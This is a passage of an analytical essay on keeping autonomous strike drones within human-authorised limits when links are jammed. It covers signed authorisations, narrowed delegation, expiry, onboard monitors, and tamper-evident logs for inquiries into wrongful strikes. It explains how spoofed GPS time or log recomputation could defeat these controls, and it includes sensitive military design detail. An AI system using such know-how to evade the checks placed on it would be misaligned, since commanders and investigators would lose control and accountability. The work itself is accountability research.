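To sign the file, the commander's device computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character. The device combines the fingerprint with a private key, a number it keeps secret, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the file and was made with the commander's private key. If somebody changes 15:00 to 16:00, the signature no longer matches, and nobody can make a new one without the private key.

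The drone can do all its checking without a radio:

1. Before the flight, the unit installs the commander's public key on the drone and sets its clock.
2. The operator loads the authorisation. The drone checks the signature and compares the serial number and software version with its own. If anything doesn't match, the warhead stays unarmed.
3. In flight, the drone keeps comparing the time and its position with the limits.
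4. Just before an attack, it repeats the checks, compares the target with the permitted class and subtracts one from the number of attacks left.
5. If a check fails, it doesn't attack.

Civil drones offer a precedent in India's "No Permission, No Takeoff" rule, which requires a drone to hold a signed permission before it flies. *Augmenting Public Key Infrastructure(PKI) to PX4 source code*, an engineer's project account, describes a plan to meet the rule by making a common flight controller validate the permission on board. The drone would return to its launch point if it broke the area or time limit, and the engineer planned to test this in simulation.

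A weapon has to do the same while an enemy interferes with its sensors. Its clock is easier to protect than its position estimate. Many drones correct their clocks from GPS, so an enemy who sends a false, earlier time could extend an authorisation indefinitely. The drone should therefore ignore time corrections after launch and rely on its own clock, since even a cheap quartz clock drifts by only roughly a tenth of a second in an hour. If jamming leaves the drone unsure of its position by up to 300 metres, it should stay 300 metres inside the boundary, which roughly halves the usable area of the 2 km square.

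The signature shows only that someone used the commander's key to approve this exact file, not that the commander read it. If officers lend their keys to assistants to save time, an inquiry will trace the attack to the wrong person.

### Handing authority down without widening it

Commanders usually approve attacks by narrowing an existing approval. Suppose a brigade commander authorises up to ten attacks on military vehicles in a 10 km square over six hours. A company commander cuts this to a 2 km square for one hour, and an operator limits one drone to the fields north of a road for thirty minutes. Each of them may remove authority but not add any, so the drone may attack only where all three areas overlap and only until the earliest of the three end times. If part of the company commander's square lies outside the brigade commander's, the drone may not attack there.

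Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call this rule a permission ceiling. The ceiling is part of their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a November 2026 design for linking AI agents to the people legally responsible for them. AULA registers each system to a responsible person or organisation and turns orders into rules that a computer can evaluate. A component called the legal interlock tests each proposed act against the rules before the system carries it out. When one system passes authority to another, the recipient gets a credential that the interlock checks against every credential above it.

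Older work on computer security shows how to do the narrowing without contacting headquarters. According to *AIP* (2026), OAuth, the most widely deployed framework for granting software access, lets only the central server narrow a permission. A company commander cut off from headquarters could therefore pass on the whole of the brigade's authority or none of it. Macaroons, a kind of permission that computer scientists introduced in 2014, let whoever holds the permission narrow it. *CAPMAS* (2026), which applies them to AI agents in an office, gives the basic step:

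new signature = HMAC(old signature, new restriction)

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. When the company commander adds the restriction "2 km square", HMAC combines it with the old signature to produce a new one, and the commander passes on only the new signature. The operator can add a further restriction but can't remove the commander's, because that would require the old signature.

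To check a macaroon offline, a drone needs the secret key used to create it, and an enemy who extracts that key from a captured drone can create new authorisations. Biscuit tokens, which *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes alongside macaroons, use public-key signatures instead. A captured drone would give the enemy only a public key, which can check authorisations but not create them.

A limit on the number of attacks can't simply be copied to each drone. Suppose each drone carries several munitions and the company commander copies "up to ten attacks" into the files of ten drones. No file exceeds the brigade's limit, but together the drones could make a hundred attacks. AULA provides for ceilings on a whole group of agents, which works while the members can report to a common tally. If the drones can't communicate, someone has to divide the ten attacks among them before launch. Fallbacks are also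 hard to narrow, because it isn't obvious whether landing in a field is more or less restrictive than flying home. The brigade commander would have to list the permitted ones.

For weapons, AULA is only a proposal. The signatures it relies on are mature technology, but the rest has not been proven. Blycha and colleagues report that a version is running in simulations at a supercomputing facility to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without it, but the results are still to come. Their main example is a fictional mission involving an unarmed rescue drone in the mountains. They leave autonomous weapons and the detailed mechanics of the permission ceiling to a later paper, and acknowledge that their claims about preventing failures need a formal specification and a threat model. They also disclose patent applications by two companies, so the design has commercial as well as academic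 backers.

### Who leads when the lead drone is gone

In many swarm designs, one drone divides up the search area and assigns targets to the others. The enemy may shoot that drone down, or jamming may cut it off from the rest.

Blycha and colleagues deal mainly with who answers for the weapon. Each follower drone's credential derives from the leader drone's, which derives from the commander's approval, so an inquiry can trace a follower's strike to the commander even after both drones have been destroyed. The drones still in the air also need a rule for which of them may assign targets next.

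The simplest rule is that no drone may assign new tasks when no one can reach the group. Each drone keeps the authority it already has until that authority expires. This is safe but wasteful, because two drones may search the same field while another goes unsearched.

The commander could instead sign a list of successors, so that drone 2 takes over if it hears nothing from drone 1 for thirty seconds. But drone 1 may still be operating. If jamming splits a swarm of seven into a group of three led by drone 1 and a group of four that includes drone 2, drone 2 will take over the group of four, and both leaders will assign attacks from the same allowance.

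Engineers who build computer networks have the same problem and usually solve it in one of two ways. The first is to let a group have a leader only if it contains a majority of the swarm, which here means at least four of the seven drones. Two separate groups can't both have a majority, and the old leader has to step down if it is in contact with only two followers. But once the enemy has destroyed four drones, the other three can never choose a leader again. The second is to give leaders fixed shifts. If drone 1 may assign targets until 14:20 and drone 2 from 14:21, there is never more than one leader, provided the clocks agree. But if the enemy shoots down drone 1 at 14:05, the swarm has no leader for sixteen minutes.

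With either method, the commander must approve the rule before launch, and the new leader must get no more authority than the old one had. A drone that takes over a swarm takes over only the tasks, unlike a sergeant who takes over a platoon, so the commander still answers for the tasks the drone assigns.

### Why nobody can cancel an approval without a link

When the commander in the imagined mission hears that the enemy has left, the file on the drone doesn't change. The signature still matches, the drone is inside the area and the hour isn't over, so every check passes.

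Designers of permissions for civil AI agents face the same limit. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), revoking a permission that the receiver checks purely offline is "extremely hard or even impossible". The receiver could consult a service that tracks valid permissions, but that requires a connection. AULA's "legal kill switch", which acts as a hardware stop in a physical machine, works only if the machine receives the signal. The problem is worse if the enemy captures a drone and uses its credential to send instructions to the swarm. Headquarters can revoke the credential, but drones that are out of contact will go on accepting it.

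When no one can reach a drone to revoke its authority, an expiry time can limit that authority instead, because the drone can check it alone. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests permissions that last about five minutes and that agents must keep refreshing. Blycha and colleagues point out that the expiry time then limits how long anyone can still rely on a revoked credential.

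The commander could sign a ten-minute authorisation for the drone and have the ground station renew it every minute while the link works. To cancel the attack, the commander stops the renewals. The drone can't distinguish a cancellation from jamming, but it stops attacking in both cases. In the imagined mission, the last renewal would have arrived no later than the twentieth minute, so the authorisation would have lapsed by the thirtieth, probably a few seconds before the strike on the truck. With a fifteen-minute limit, the drone would still have been authorised to attack.

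An expiry time does little to limit a weapon's authority unless a person decides on each renewal. If the ground station sends renewals automatically, they show only that the radio works. The time before expiry also has to suit a weapon. A sample credential that Blycha and colleagues print, for a software agent buying data licences, has more than three months left when the agent uses it. That may be reasonable in an office, but it would hardly limit a weapon on a battlefield.

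### How long should an approval last?

A short limit stops drones that should have carried on, and a long one lets them act on old information. A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose that the facts behind an approval change at a rate of 0.5 an hour, or once every two hours on average, and that outages last 10 minutes on average. Suppose also that both follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of a change, or of the link returning, is the same in every minute however long the wait has already been. If the link fails just after a renewal and the limit is T minutes, then:

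chance that the approval is out of date at expiry = 1 − e^(−0.5 × T/60)

chance that the outage outlasts the approval = e^(−T/10)

| Limit | Out of date at expiry | Out of date at a random moment before expiry | Outages that outlast it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% | 4% | 37% |
| 30 minutes | 22% | 12% | 5% |
| 60 minutes | 39% | 21% | 0.25% |

The middle column matters because drones don't all wait until the last second to attack. Extending an approval from 10 minutes to 30 saves most of the missions that a short outage would have ended, but produces nearly three times as many out-of-date approvals. Extending it from 30 to 60 saves few more missions and nearly doubles the share of approvals that are out of date. On these figures, an hour is hard to justify unless the target is fixed, like a bridge. An out-of-date approval doesn't always lead to a wrongful strike, because the only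 change may be that the enemy column has grown.

The model treats outages as random, but an enemy can cause them deliberately. An enemy who learns that approvals last 10 minutes can jam for 11, and the 37% then becomes 100%. A 30-minute limit only forces the enemy to jam for longer. The commander could keep the limits secret or vary them between drones, but an enemy who watches enough flights will probably work out the range.

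The original model also wrongly assumes that the facts change no faster during jamming, when enemies are most likely to jam just before they move. If the facts change 3 times an hour during jamming, a 10-minute approval has a 39% chance of being out of date when it expires, the same as a 60-minute approval in the original model. Commanders should base the time limit on how quickly things might change during jamming, and treat the average length of past outages as weak evidence about the next one.

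### What a monitor on board can and cannot check

A time limit is useless if the targeting software can bypass it. The safer design puts the checks in a separate monitor, a small computer between the targeting software and the warhead. The targeting software proposes an attack, and the monitor supplies the arming signal only if the attack is within the limits. AULA does something similar by placing some of its rules on dedicated hardware inside the machine. In the rescue example, the chip blocks any manoeuvre that breaks those rules, with or without a communications link.

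Separation helps only if the two parts fail for different reasons. Suppose the targeting software takes the weapon outside the permitted area on one flight in a hundred, and the monitor misses one such error in a hundred. If the faults are independent, both fail on one flight in 10,000. But if both use the same GPS receiver, a false signal can give both the wrong position, and the combined rate can rise towards one in a hundred. The monitor therefore needs its own clock and, ideally, its own way of estimating position. It should also be simple, because engineers can almost completely test a program that compares two times, which they can't do with one that recognises vehicles.

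The US military's C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, combines automatic limits with human confirmation. Scharre explains that the system creates a zone around each friendly aircraft into which it won't fire. An operator also confirms that each target is a rocket or mortar shell before the gun fires, but a drone whose communications are jammed would have only the automatic limits.

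A monitor can measure time and position and count attacks, but it can't do the operator's job, because it relies on the targeting software to identify targets. If that software labels a farmer's truck a "military vehicle", the monitor will treat it as a permitted target. A second recognition program might catch the mistake, but it may well make the same one if its developers trained it on similar pictures. People are harder still to identify, because whether someone is a civilian depends on what they do and which organisation they belong to, and a camera can't reliably show either. A soldier who is surrendering may also look much like one who is not.

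Automatic checks can miss what a person would notice, as in an incident Scharre recounts from the 1999 air war over Kosovo. An American crew was steering a bomb towards coordinates supplied by headquarters, expecting to hit an enemy radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. A monitor would have detected no fault, because the bomb was on time and heading for the approved coordinates. A stored map of protected sites might have saved the church, but only if the map included it.

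Blycha and colleagues accept this limit. In their design, the commander and a legal officer still judge distinction and proportionality, although software may inform those judgements. They also sensibly propose that a program that learns may narrow a system's authority but never widen it. On the drone, a program that looks for signs of civilians could block an attack but never approve one that the monitor had refused. If the program is wrong, the usual result is a lost mission rather than a farmer's death, though it will also miss some civilians.

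AULA can refer a doubtful case to a person or require two officers to approve certain attacks separately, but neither works during jamming. Blycha and colleagues say that how an interlock should behave when it can't reach its control system still needs to be specified. For a weapon, the safe rule is to treat an unanswered request for approval as a refusal. Otherwise, jamming would remove the second approval from the attacks that the commander thought needed it.

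### Does expiry hand the enemy an off switch?

Soldiers have the same reason to dislike expiry as to dislike drones that turn back when the link fails, which is that an enemy with a strong enough jammer can defeat the weapon without shooting at it. Scharre groups the possible rules for vehicles that have lost communications into three:

- **Fail-safe:** the vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming.
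- **Fail-dangerous:** it may also use limited lethal force to defend itself.
- **Fail-deadly:** it may also attack new targets that nobody has approved.

These permissions can expire at different times. A commander could let the power to choose new targets lapse after two minutes without contact, while the power to strike a radar that a person had picked lasts for an hour. Jamming would then still stop the riskiest part, the search through farmland, but it wouldn't protect the radar. AULA allows for this, since the end of a time limit can narrow or suspend a system's authority as well as end it.

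A better link may also help renewals get through. Scharre suggests putting the people who approve attacks in vehicles close behind the uncrewed ones, within reach of short-range, jam-resistant links. In the earlier example of a 10-watt jammer 5 km from the drone, moving the operator from 10 km away to 1 km changes the jammer's 16 dB advantage into a disadvantage of about 4 dB. But this also moves people closer to the enemy, which the army bought drones partly to avoid.

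Renewals also need far less capacity than ordinary control. A 128-bit message is long enough to be very hard to forge and takes 13 seconds to send at 10 bits a second. At that rate, the transmitter can put a thousand times as much energy into each bit as it could on a control link carrying 10,000 bits a second, a gain of up to 30 dB. That could overcome the jammer with a 16 dB advantage, but not the portable one 200 metres from the drone, which had a 34 dB advantage. Renewals could therefore continue until the last part of the approach, though the person sending them might have no video and would then have to rely on other reports.

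Longer jamming also puts the enemy at greater risk, because a jammer that transmits for half an hour is easier to find and attack than one that transmits for a minute.

These replies reduce the losses from expiry but don't eliminate them. Where an enemy can jam a whole front cheaply, short limits will waste drones and prevent some attacks that would have saved lives. This objection is convincing against one short limit for every weapon, but much less so against a limit that the commander sets for each mission. A commander who wants a weapon to operate for an hour over an empty desert can authorize that and answer for it. In 2016, Scharre thought the value of fully autonomous weapons for offensive attacks was unclear and saw a better case for letting uncrewed vehicles defend themselves. The war in Ukraine has since strengthened the case for attacking despite jamming, though mostly with drones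 that finish an attack on a target a person has marked.

### Cutting the link on purpose

Testers can check whether the limits hold by deliberately breaking the link, which engineers call fault injection. In each trial, they launch the drone with an authorisation, cut the link at a random moment and record whether the drone attacks outside the limits. They should also block only the commands, restore the link just as the authorisation expires, send a false GPS time and remove the lead drone from a swarm.

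Suppose the drone completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^300, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this bound is 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Even at a 1% rate, an army that flies a thousand such drones a week could have ten failures in that week.

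The bound applies only if the testers drew the trial conditions at random from the conditions they want to make a claim about. A drone that behaved well over a desert may not do so over a town where buildings reflect GPS signals. An enemy will also look for a combination of jamming and false signals that makes the drone fail, rather than choosing conditions at random. Some of the testers should therefore try to make the drone fail, though their results won't yield a neat percentage. New software makes the old trials much weaker evidence, which is a good reason for the authorisation to name the software version.

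Testers can also fool themselves if they know which result to expect. The *NPNT Provisional testing tool*, a now-deprecated program for checking compliance with the Indian rule, produced valid and faulty permissions in random order. The faulty ones had the wrong area or time or were spurious. Neither the drone's maker nor the tester could tell beforehand which permissions the drone should accept. Weapon testers could easily copy this method.

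They also have to decide what counts as a failure. If it means only an attack outside the authorised time, area or number, a drone could pass all 300 trials even if it hit a farmer's truck in each one.

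## How can a trustworthy record survive the loss of the link or the weapon?

Testers on a range can see which trucks a drone hits. Nobody watched the last ten minutes of the imagined mission, so an inquiry into the farmer's death would depend on what the drone and its ground station had recorded. Engineers have known since the 1990s how to make such records hard to falsify. It is harder to recover the record from a weapon that blows itself up, or to make an army hand it over.

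### What an investigator needs

*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written for national security agencies, says that if a soldier uses an AI-enabled weapon and the result violates the law of war, investigators should be able to re-create what happened from audit trails and other documents. It warns that this will raise costs and take significant work. An inquiry into the imagined mission would need at least seven items.

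| Item | What it would tell an inquiry | Where a copy exists after the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Who approved the attack, and within what limits | On the ground and on the drone |
| Software and model version | Which program to test again | On the ground and on the drone, if the unit noted it at launch |
| Link state | When commands stopped arriving, and when the video stopped | Half on the ground, half on the drone |
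| Sensor data at selection | What the camera saw | On the drone only |
| Target classification and score | How the software labelled the truck, and how strongly | On the drone only |
| Action | Whether the drone's checks passed, and whether it attacked | On the drone only, apart from the wreckage |
| Time | The order of events, and whether the hour had run out | On the ground up to the jamming, then on the drone only |

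The score is a number that the software attaches to its label. A score of 71 out of 100 for "military vehicle" doesn't mean a 71% chance that the label is right, unless the developers have checked such scores against results. Investigators would therefore want the test records too.

The unit can secure the first two items before take-off by keeping the signed authorisation and a fingerprint of the drone's software. *AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that such a fingerprint gives inspectors a record of what they should find in the weapon. Records from after the jamming are harder to secure. *Towards a Self-rescuing System for UAVs Under GNSS Attack* (2024) reports that for civilian drones made by the Chinese company DJI, the text log on the pilot's mobile device runs until the motors stop or the signal fails. If the army's ground station works the same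 way, its record ends at 14:20, ten minutes before the strike.

The rest has to come from an onboard recorder. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes a black box that stores every sensor reading with its time and source, along with the action the aircraft took in response. That would cover most of the items in the table. But the same box would also run the mission, which seems unwise because a single fault could both cause a bad strike and damage the only record of it.

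Few rules require any of this. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that regulations already require end-to-end traceability for vehicle software but not for drones, and predicts that the first such rule for drones will probably follow an incident. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) finds no unified standard for flight logs on small drones. The Pentagon's rule on auditable technology doesn't specify flight logs either.

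### How linked fingerprints expose a change

A tamper-evident log uses the same kind of fingerprint as a signed authorisation, except that each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i, and H is the function that computes it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to the computer scientists Haber and Stornetta, who used it to prove when someone had written a document.

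A toy version of the fingerprint can be computed on a pocket calculator. For each entry, you multiply the previous fingerprint by 3, add every number in the entry's text (reading 14:20 as 1420) and keep the last three digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint. Suppose that after the strike, someone changes the score from 71 to 97 to make the drone's mistake look more excusable.

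| No. | Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00, launch, authorisation valid | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 14:20, link lost, search begins | 620 | 620 |
| 3 | 14:29, "military vehicle" selected, score 71 | 360 | 386 |
| 4 | 14:29, checks passed, warhead armed | 509 | 587 |
| 5 | 14:30, attack | 957 | 191 |

If the forger changes only the score, the log still shows the fingerprint 360 beside an entry that now produces 386. If the forger corrects that fingerprint, the fourth no longer matches, and correcting the fourth makes the fifth wrong. The forger could easily get around the toy function by adding 26 to one number and subtracting it from another in the same entry. With a real function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same fingerprint.

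But the forger can recalculate all three fingerprints and produce a consistent log that ends in 191. The forgery can then be detected only if someone else has kept a copy of 957 or of either of the two fingerprints before it. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes such a log for robots, therefore calls it tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a similar design, periodically signs the latest fingerprint or deposits it with a separate trusted service. The longer the interval between deposits, the more recent history someone could remove without immediate detection, so a high-risk system might make one after every important action. But a jammed drone can't deposit anything, so it also needs protection that works on board.

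### Keys that the drone erases

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, offered such protection in 1998. They had in mind devices such as electronic wallets, which an attacker might capture and which only occasionally contact a bank's computer. Adapted to the drone, their method has five steps:

1. Before launch, the drone and a trusted computer on the ground share a secret key.
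2. The drone writes an entry, computes its linked fingerprint and seals it with the current key: seal(i) = HMAC(key(i), h(i)).
3. It computes the next key from the current one: key(i+1) = H(key(i)).
4. It permanently erases the current key.
5. After the flight, the trusted computer starts from the first key, works out all the later ones and checks every seal.

An enemy who captures the drone after the fifth entry finds only the sixth key. To change the score in entry three, the enemy would need the third key, and can't run H backwards to recover it. The enemy can still add false entries from the sixth onwards, and can also alter the latest entry if the drone hasn't yet erased the key for it.

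Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from the same sequence, so a captor can't read entries made before the capture. An army would like this because its logs show how its drones search. But the Ukrainian experts in Zaporizhzhia could examine the Russian module partly because it was unencrypted. If every army encrypted its logs, the side under attack would usually learn less, and investigations would depend more on the side that launched the weapon.

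The army holds the first key, so it can also forge the log by producing valid seals for a false history. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter point out that outsiders can't verify logs built on shared secrets, and that versions based on public-key signatures need much more computation. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents a high-performance design for ordinary computers, but the design still assumes that the logger and the auditor share a secret at the start. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises the same kind of objection to Amazon's cloud logs, which require users to trust Amazon as the operator and so fail if Amazon is a party to the dispute. The army would be in the same position if the farmer's family sued it. It could give the first key to an independent inspector and keep no copy, or pay for drones that can produce public-key signatures.

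### When the end of the log is missing

Removing the end of a log is easier than changing the middle. If someone deletes the last two entries, the drone's log ends with the selection of a vehicle at 14:29, and every remaining fingerprint and seal still matches. A reader might conclude that the drone selected the truck and never attacked it. Schneier and Kelsey stress that cryptography can't prevent deletion. It can reveal that entries are missing, but only if the machine eventually contacts the trusted computer.

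Regular entries can reveal that the end of a log is missing. If the drone writes one every second, even when nothing happens, and its log ends at 14:29:12, a villager's video that puts the explosion at 14:30:00 would show that about 48 entries are missing. The drone can also write a closing entry and erase its last key, so that nobody can add to the log or make it appear to end earlier. A one-way drone would have to do this just before it detonates. A missing closing entry is only weak evidence of tampering, because the enemy may have shot the drone down. The *Traceable World State* prototype doesn't yet handle recovery from an interrupted final entry, though many weapons' logs would end that way.

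Other vehicles can hold copies of the latest fingerprint. Schneier and Kelsey describe how two machines can link their logs. Suppose that at 14:25 the drone sends its latest fingerprint and the time to a second drone. The second drone checks that the time is roughly right and writes the fingerprint and time into its own log. It then replies with its own latest fingerprint, which the first drone logs. If the second drone gets home, nobody can alter the first drone's log up to 14:25, or claim that it ended earlier, without also forging the second drone's log.

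These messages are short. A 256-bit fingerprint takes 26 seconds to send at 10 bits a second, the slow rate that could carry renewals through fairly heavy jamming. Schneier and Kelsey shortened a fingerprint to 20 decimal digits so that someone could read it out over a voice line. At the same rate, 20 digits would take about seven seconds to send but would be less secure.

If the army holds all the copies of a log, it could keep two versions and show them to different inquiries. *NovaFabric* counters this by having independent witnesses sign each checkpoint. But a fingerprint, which is a number computed from the log, can only confirm that a surviving log is genuine. If the first drone's log burns, the fingerprint stored on the second drone can't be used to recover it.

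### Clocks without satellite time

If the unit sets the drone's clock just before launch, the clock will drift too little during the mission to matter. If nobody has set it for a month, it may be more than a minute out. The drone should also log satellite time alongside its own, so that a false satellite signal shows up as a sudden change in the difference between the two.

Even a small clock error can affect who seems responsible for an attack. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a way to check, after an attack, that a person had commanded it. One test is that the command's time at the operator's console must come before the weapon's firing time. If a weapon fires one second after the command but its clock is two seconds behind the console's, the records would show it firing a second before the command, and an attack under human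 control would look autonomous.

While the link works, the drone and the ground station can measure the difference between their clocks. Suppose the station sends a message at 14:10:00.0 by its own clock. The drone receives it at 14:10:02.1 by the drone's clock and replies at once, and the reply reaches the station at 14:10:00.2 station time. If the message and the reply took equally long, the drone received the message at 14:10:00.1 station time, so its clock is 2.0 seconds ahead. This estimate can be wrong by at most 0.1 seconds, half the round trip. Investigators can then subtract 2.0 seconds from the time of every later entry in the drone's record.

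Linked logs can put some events in order without any clock. If the second drone's log contains the fingerprint of the first drone's entry 40, the first drone wrote that entry before the second received the fingerprint, whatever their clocks showed. *Spectrum of Liability* (2026), on radio evidence from incidents at sea, adds trusted time marks at intervals so that outsiders can verify when a recording was made as well as its contents. The jammed drone would have received its last mark by 14:20. After that, its log could prove the order of events, but their exact times would depend on its own clock.

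### Sending and merging records when contact returns

A drone can store data while it is out of contact and send it when the link returns, which engineers call store-and-forward. In a fictional rescue mission by Blycha and colleagues, a drone does this with each decision its legal interlock makes while out of contact, and each record is tied to the authority under which the drone acted.

The drone should send the most useful items first, because the link may fail again. On a link that carries 10,000 bits a second, the latest fingerprint takes about 0.03 seconds, a 200-byte summary of an attack takes 0.16 seconds, and a 20-kilobyte picture of the target takes 16 seconds. Ten minutes of video at 2 million bits a second would take 33 hours, so it would have to wait until the drone landed. The drone should keep its copy until the ground station confirms receipt. If the confirmation is lost, the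 drone will send the same entries again, and the station can use the entry numbers to discard duplicates.

Investigators then have to combine several logs. They should keep each one whole, because splicing entries from one log into another would break both chains of fingerprints. *Traceable World State* likewise assumes that only one program writes to each log. Investigators can check each log separately, correct for clock differences and build a joint timeline that refers back to the original logs.

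Suppose the commander sent recalls from 14:22 to 14:24, and the drone survived the mission. The ground log shows twelve recalls going out. The drone's log shows its last valid command at 14:20 and no recall. Together, the logs show that the commander tried to stop the attack and couldn't have known at the time that no recall got through. If the drone's log showed a recall arriving at 14:23, the inquiry would ask the developers why the drone hadn't acted on it.

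### When the weapon destroys its recorder

Blycha and colleagues argue that the interlock leaves a full legal record of what an AI agent did, even if the agent existed for only thirty seconds. That may work for software on a server, but when a one-way drone like the imagined one explodes, it destroys any record that hasn't already left the aircraft.

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) suggests sending a self-destructing weapon's data to the control station before the attack and storing it there, although Altmann acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need to be devised. Jamming makes this harder, but perhaps less than expected, because it can block commands to the drone without blocking the drone's own signals. A drone that has stopped receiving commands should therefore try to send its summary anyway. This won't help if a hill blocks the signal or a second jammer covers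 the operator's receiver.

Transmissions can reveal the drone's position. A drone that transmits throughout a ten-minute search gives the enemy time to find it, but a 0.16-second burst just before the attack gives at most a few seconds' warning. The operator can receive the burst without transmitting, so receiving it doesn't reveal the operator's position. An army might still forbid the burst against a target that can shoot back, such as an air-defence vehicle, but it would have much less reason to forbid it against trucks.

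A second drone could also collect the summary and carry it home, but this would require flying another aircraft. A recorder built to survive the explosion would add weight, which on a small drone would reduce the drone's range or the amount of explosive it could carry. Even if the recorder survived, it would probably end up in enemy territory.

Investigators can still learn something when no log survives. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing logs as a normal feature of systems that several parties run together. It reports that an auditor without logs or names can use signals in a joint text to work out which AI agent wrote each part. Drones leave no such signals, but investigators may find serial numbers on fragments, radio intercepts and launch records. These might show which unit sent the drone and with whose approval, but probably not why its software picked the truck.

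### What an intact log cannot show

A valid chain of fingerprints shows that nobody has changed the entries since the drone wrote them. The entries may still be wrong, for example if false satellite signals gave the drone the wrong position. In the mailing-list post *Interesting bit of a quote*, Travis H. (2006) quotes John Kelsey's own warning that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

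The log also can't show why a neural network produced a particular output. Bo and colleagues point out that investigators can see a machine-learning system's inputs and outputs, but not necessarily how it got from one to the other. In the farmer's case, the log would contain a picture of a truck, the label "military vehicle" and a score of 71, but no mention of the water tank.

Investigators could test that explanation if they had the original picture and the exact model. They would first run the picture through the model to see whether they got the same label and score. Then they could erase the water tank and run the picture again. If the score fell from 71 to 12, the tank probably caused the error, though the edit might have affected the score in some other way. Investigators can't run these tests with only a label and a score, which is a good reason to store the sensor data, or at least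 one frame. The army also has to keep a working copy of every model version it has flown.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an ordinary AI log to a logbook that the crew writes. A flight data recorder is more trustworthy because a manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. The paper proposes using both, so that the log records who authorised what and separate hardware confirms which machine wrote the log. For a weapon, the recorder's maker should also be independent of the company that wrote the targeting software, since that company may be to blame.

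### Who holds the record

Even a perfect log is useless to the farmer's family if the army refuses to release it. Bo and colleagues note that outside investigators depend on states' willingness to share information, unless a binding UN Security Council decision backs them. They add that it is a sensitive question whether outsiders would get the same access to digital logs as the army's own investigators.

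Gubrud and Altmann would let the state keep the full record of each attack and give outsiders only a fingerprint of it. The record includes the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and commander, which might be stored in physical keys that they must keep under their control. A "glass box", named for its open hardware and software, stores the record's fingerprint and the time. An international body collects these fingerprints during inspections. If it later questions an attack, the state has to produce a record that matches the fingerprint.

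Altmann suggests that the body should wait until the information no longer affects the fighting, probably not much longer than a year. He thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will and considers the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. That cost does seem negligible for a large remotely piloted aircraft, but a recorder and regular inspections would be a bigger burden for a cheap drone that an army uses by the thousand. The scheme's main strength is that a state can't quietly replace an inconvenient record. The state could still claim to have lost the record, but the fingerprint would prove that it had existed.

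The scheme is less reliable when the link is lost. Immediately after an attack, the console sends its fingerprint to the weapon, and a copy on the weapon shows that the two were in contact. A drone cut off by jamming would have no copy, whether an operator had chosen the target before the link failed or the software had chosen it. Inspectors would need a record of the operator's last selection to distinguish these cases. If they treated every missing fingerprint as proof that the software chose the target, they would accuse some armies unfairly.

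Manufacturers can withhold information too, including from their customers. In a policy brief summarised by The Future Society, George Gor and Kofi Yeboah write that African states buying AI-enabled weapons rely on suppliers' claims about how the weapons identify targets. If these states can't test the claims, they may be unable to investigate failures or hold suppliers accountable. Gor and Yeboah argue that buyers can write enforceable conditions into their contracts. For logs, a contract could require the decryption keys, a description of the file format and a working copy of each model version. A small state buying a few dozen drones may struggle to get these terms, so buyers would do better to negotiate together.

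### The duty to investigate

States must investigate suspected war crimes even if their weapons kept poor records. Under the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I, they must search for people suspected of grave breaches, whatever their nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another state that will. They must also suppress lesser violations, for example through disciplinary proceedings. Bo and colleagues say a state breaches its obligations if it fails to investigate serious allegations.

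The treaties don't specify how to investigate. According to Bo and colleagues, it is widely accepted that inquiries should be independent, effective, prompt and impartial, and should use all feasible means to establish the facts. During a war, visiting the site may not be feasible. States decide what evidence to collect and how much is enough, and rarely publish the details.

Several kinds of investigation could examine the farmer's death. Some armies routinely assess the result of every strike. Safety investigators would look for a technical fault, administrative investigators would establish the facts and look for wider failings, and criminal investigators would determine whether someone committed a war crime. Bo and colleagues think administrative and safety investigations matter more for autonomous weapons because a violation may result from several small failures, with no single culprit.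 In the imagined mission, a criminal investigator might close the case after finding that the commander lacked intent, while an administrative investigator could still examine why nobody had tested the software near farms.

Apart from routine assessments, an investigation usually starts with a report, and losing the link makes a report less likely. No soldier saw the truck, so none can report a mistake. The family can complain, but the United States, for example, investigates only reports that it considers credible, and a family may not know which army's drone hit the truck. Armies could avoid this problem by treating lost contact with an armed weapon as sufficient grounds for an inquiry. Someone would then have to check what the weapon had hit, or record why they couldn't.

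Critics also accuse military investigators of favouring military sources over civilian ones and of treating each incident separately. A tamper-evident log could make the bias worse, because a sealed entry that reads "military vehicle" may look more authoritative than a family's account of its own truck, even though the log proves only what the software decided. But if investigators compared logs from many flights instead of examining one death at a time, they could find out whether the same software had made the same mistake elsewhere.

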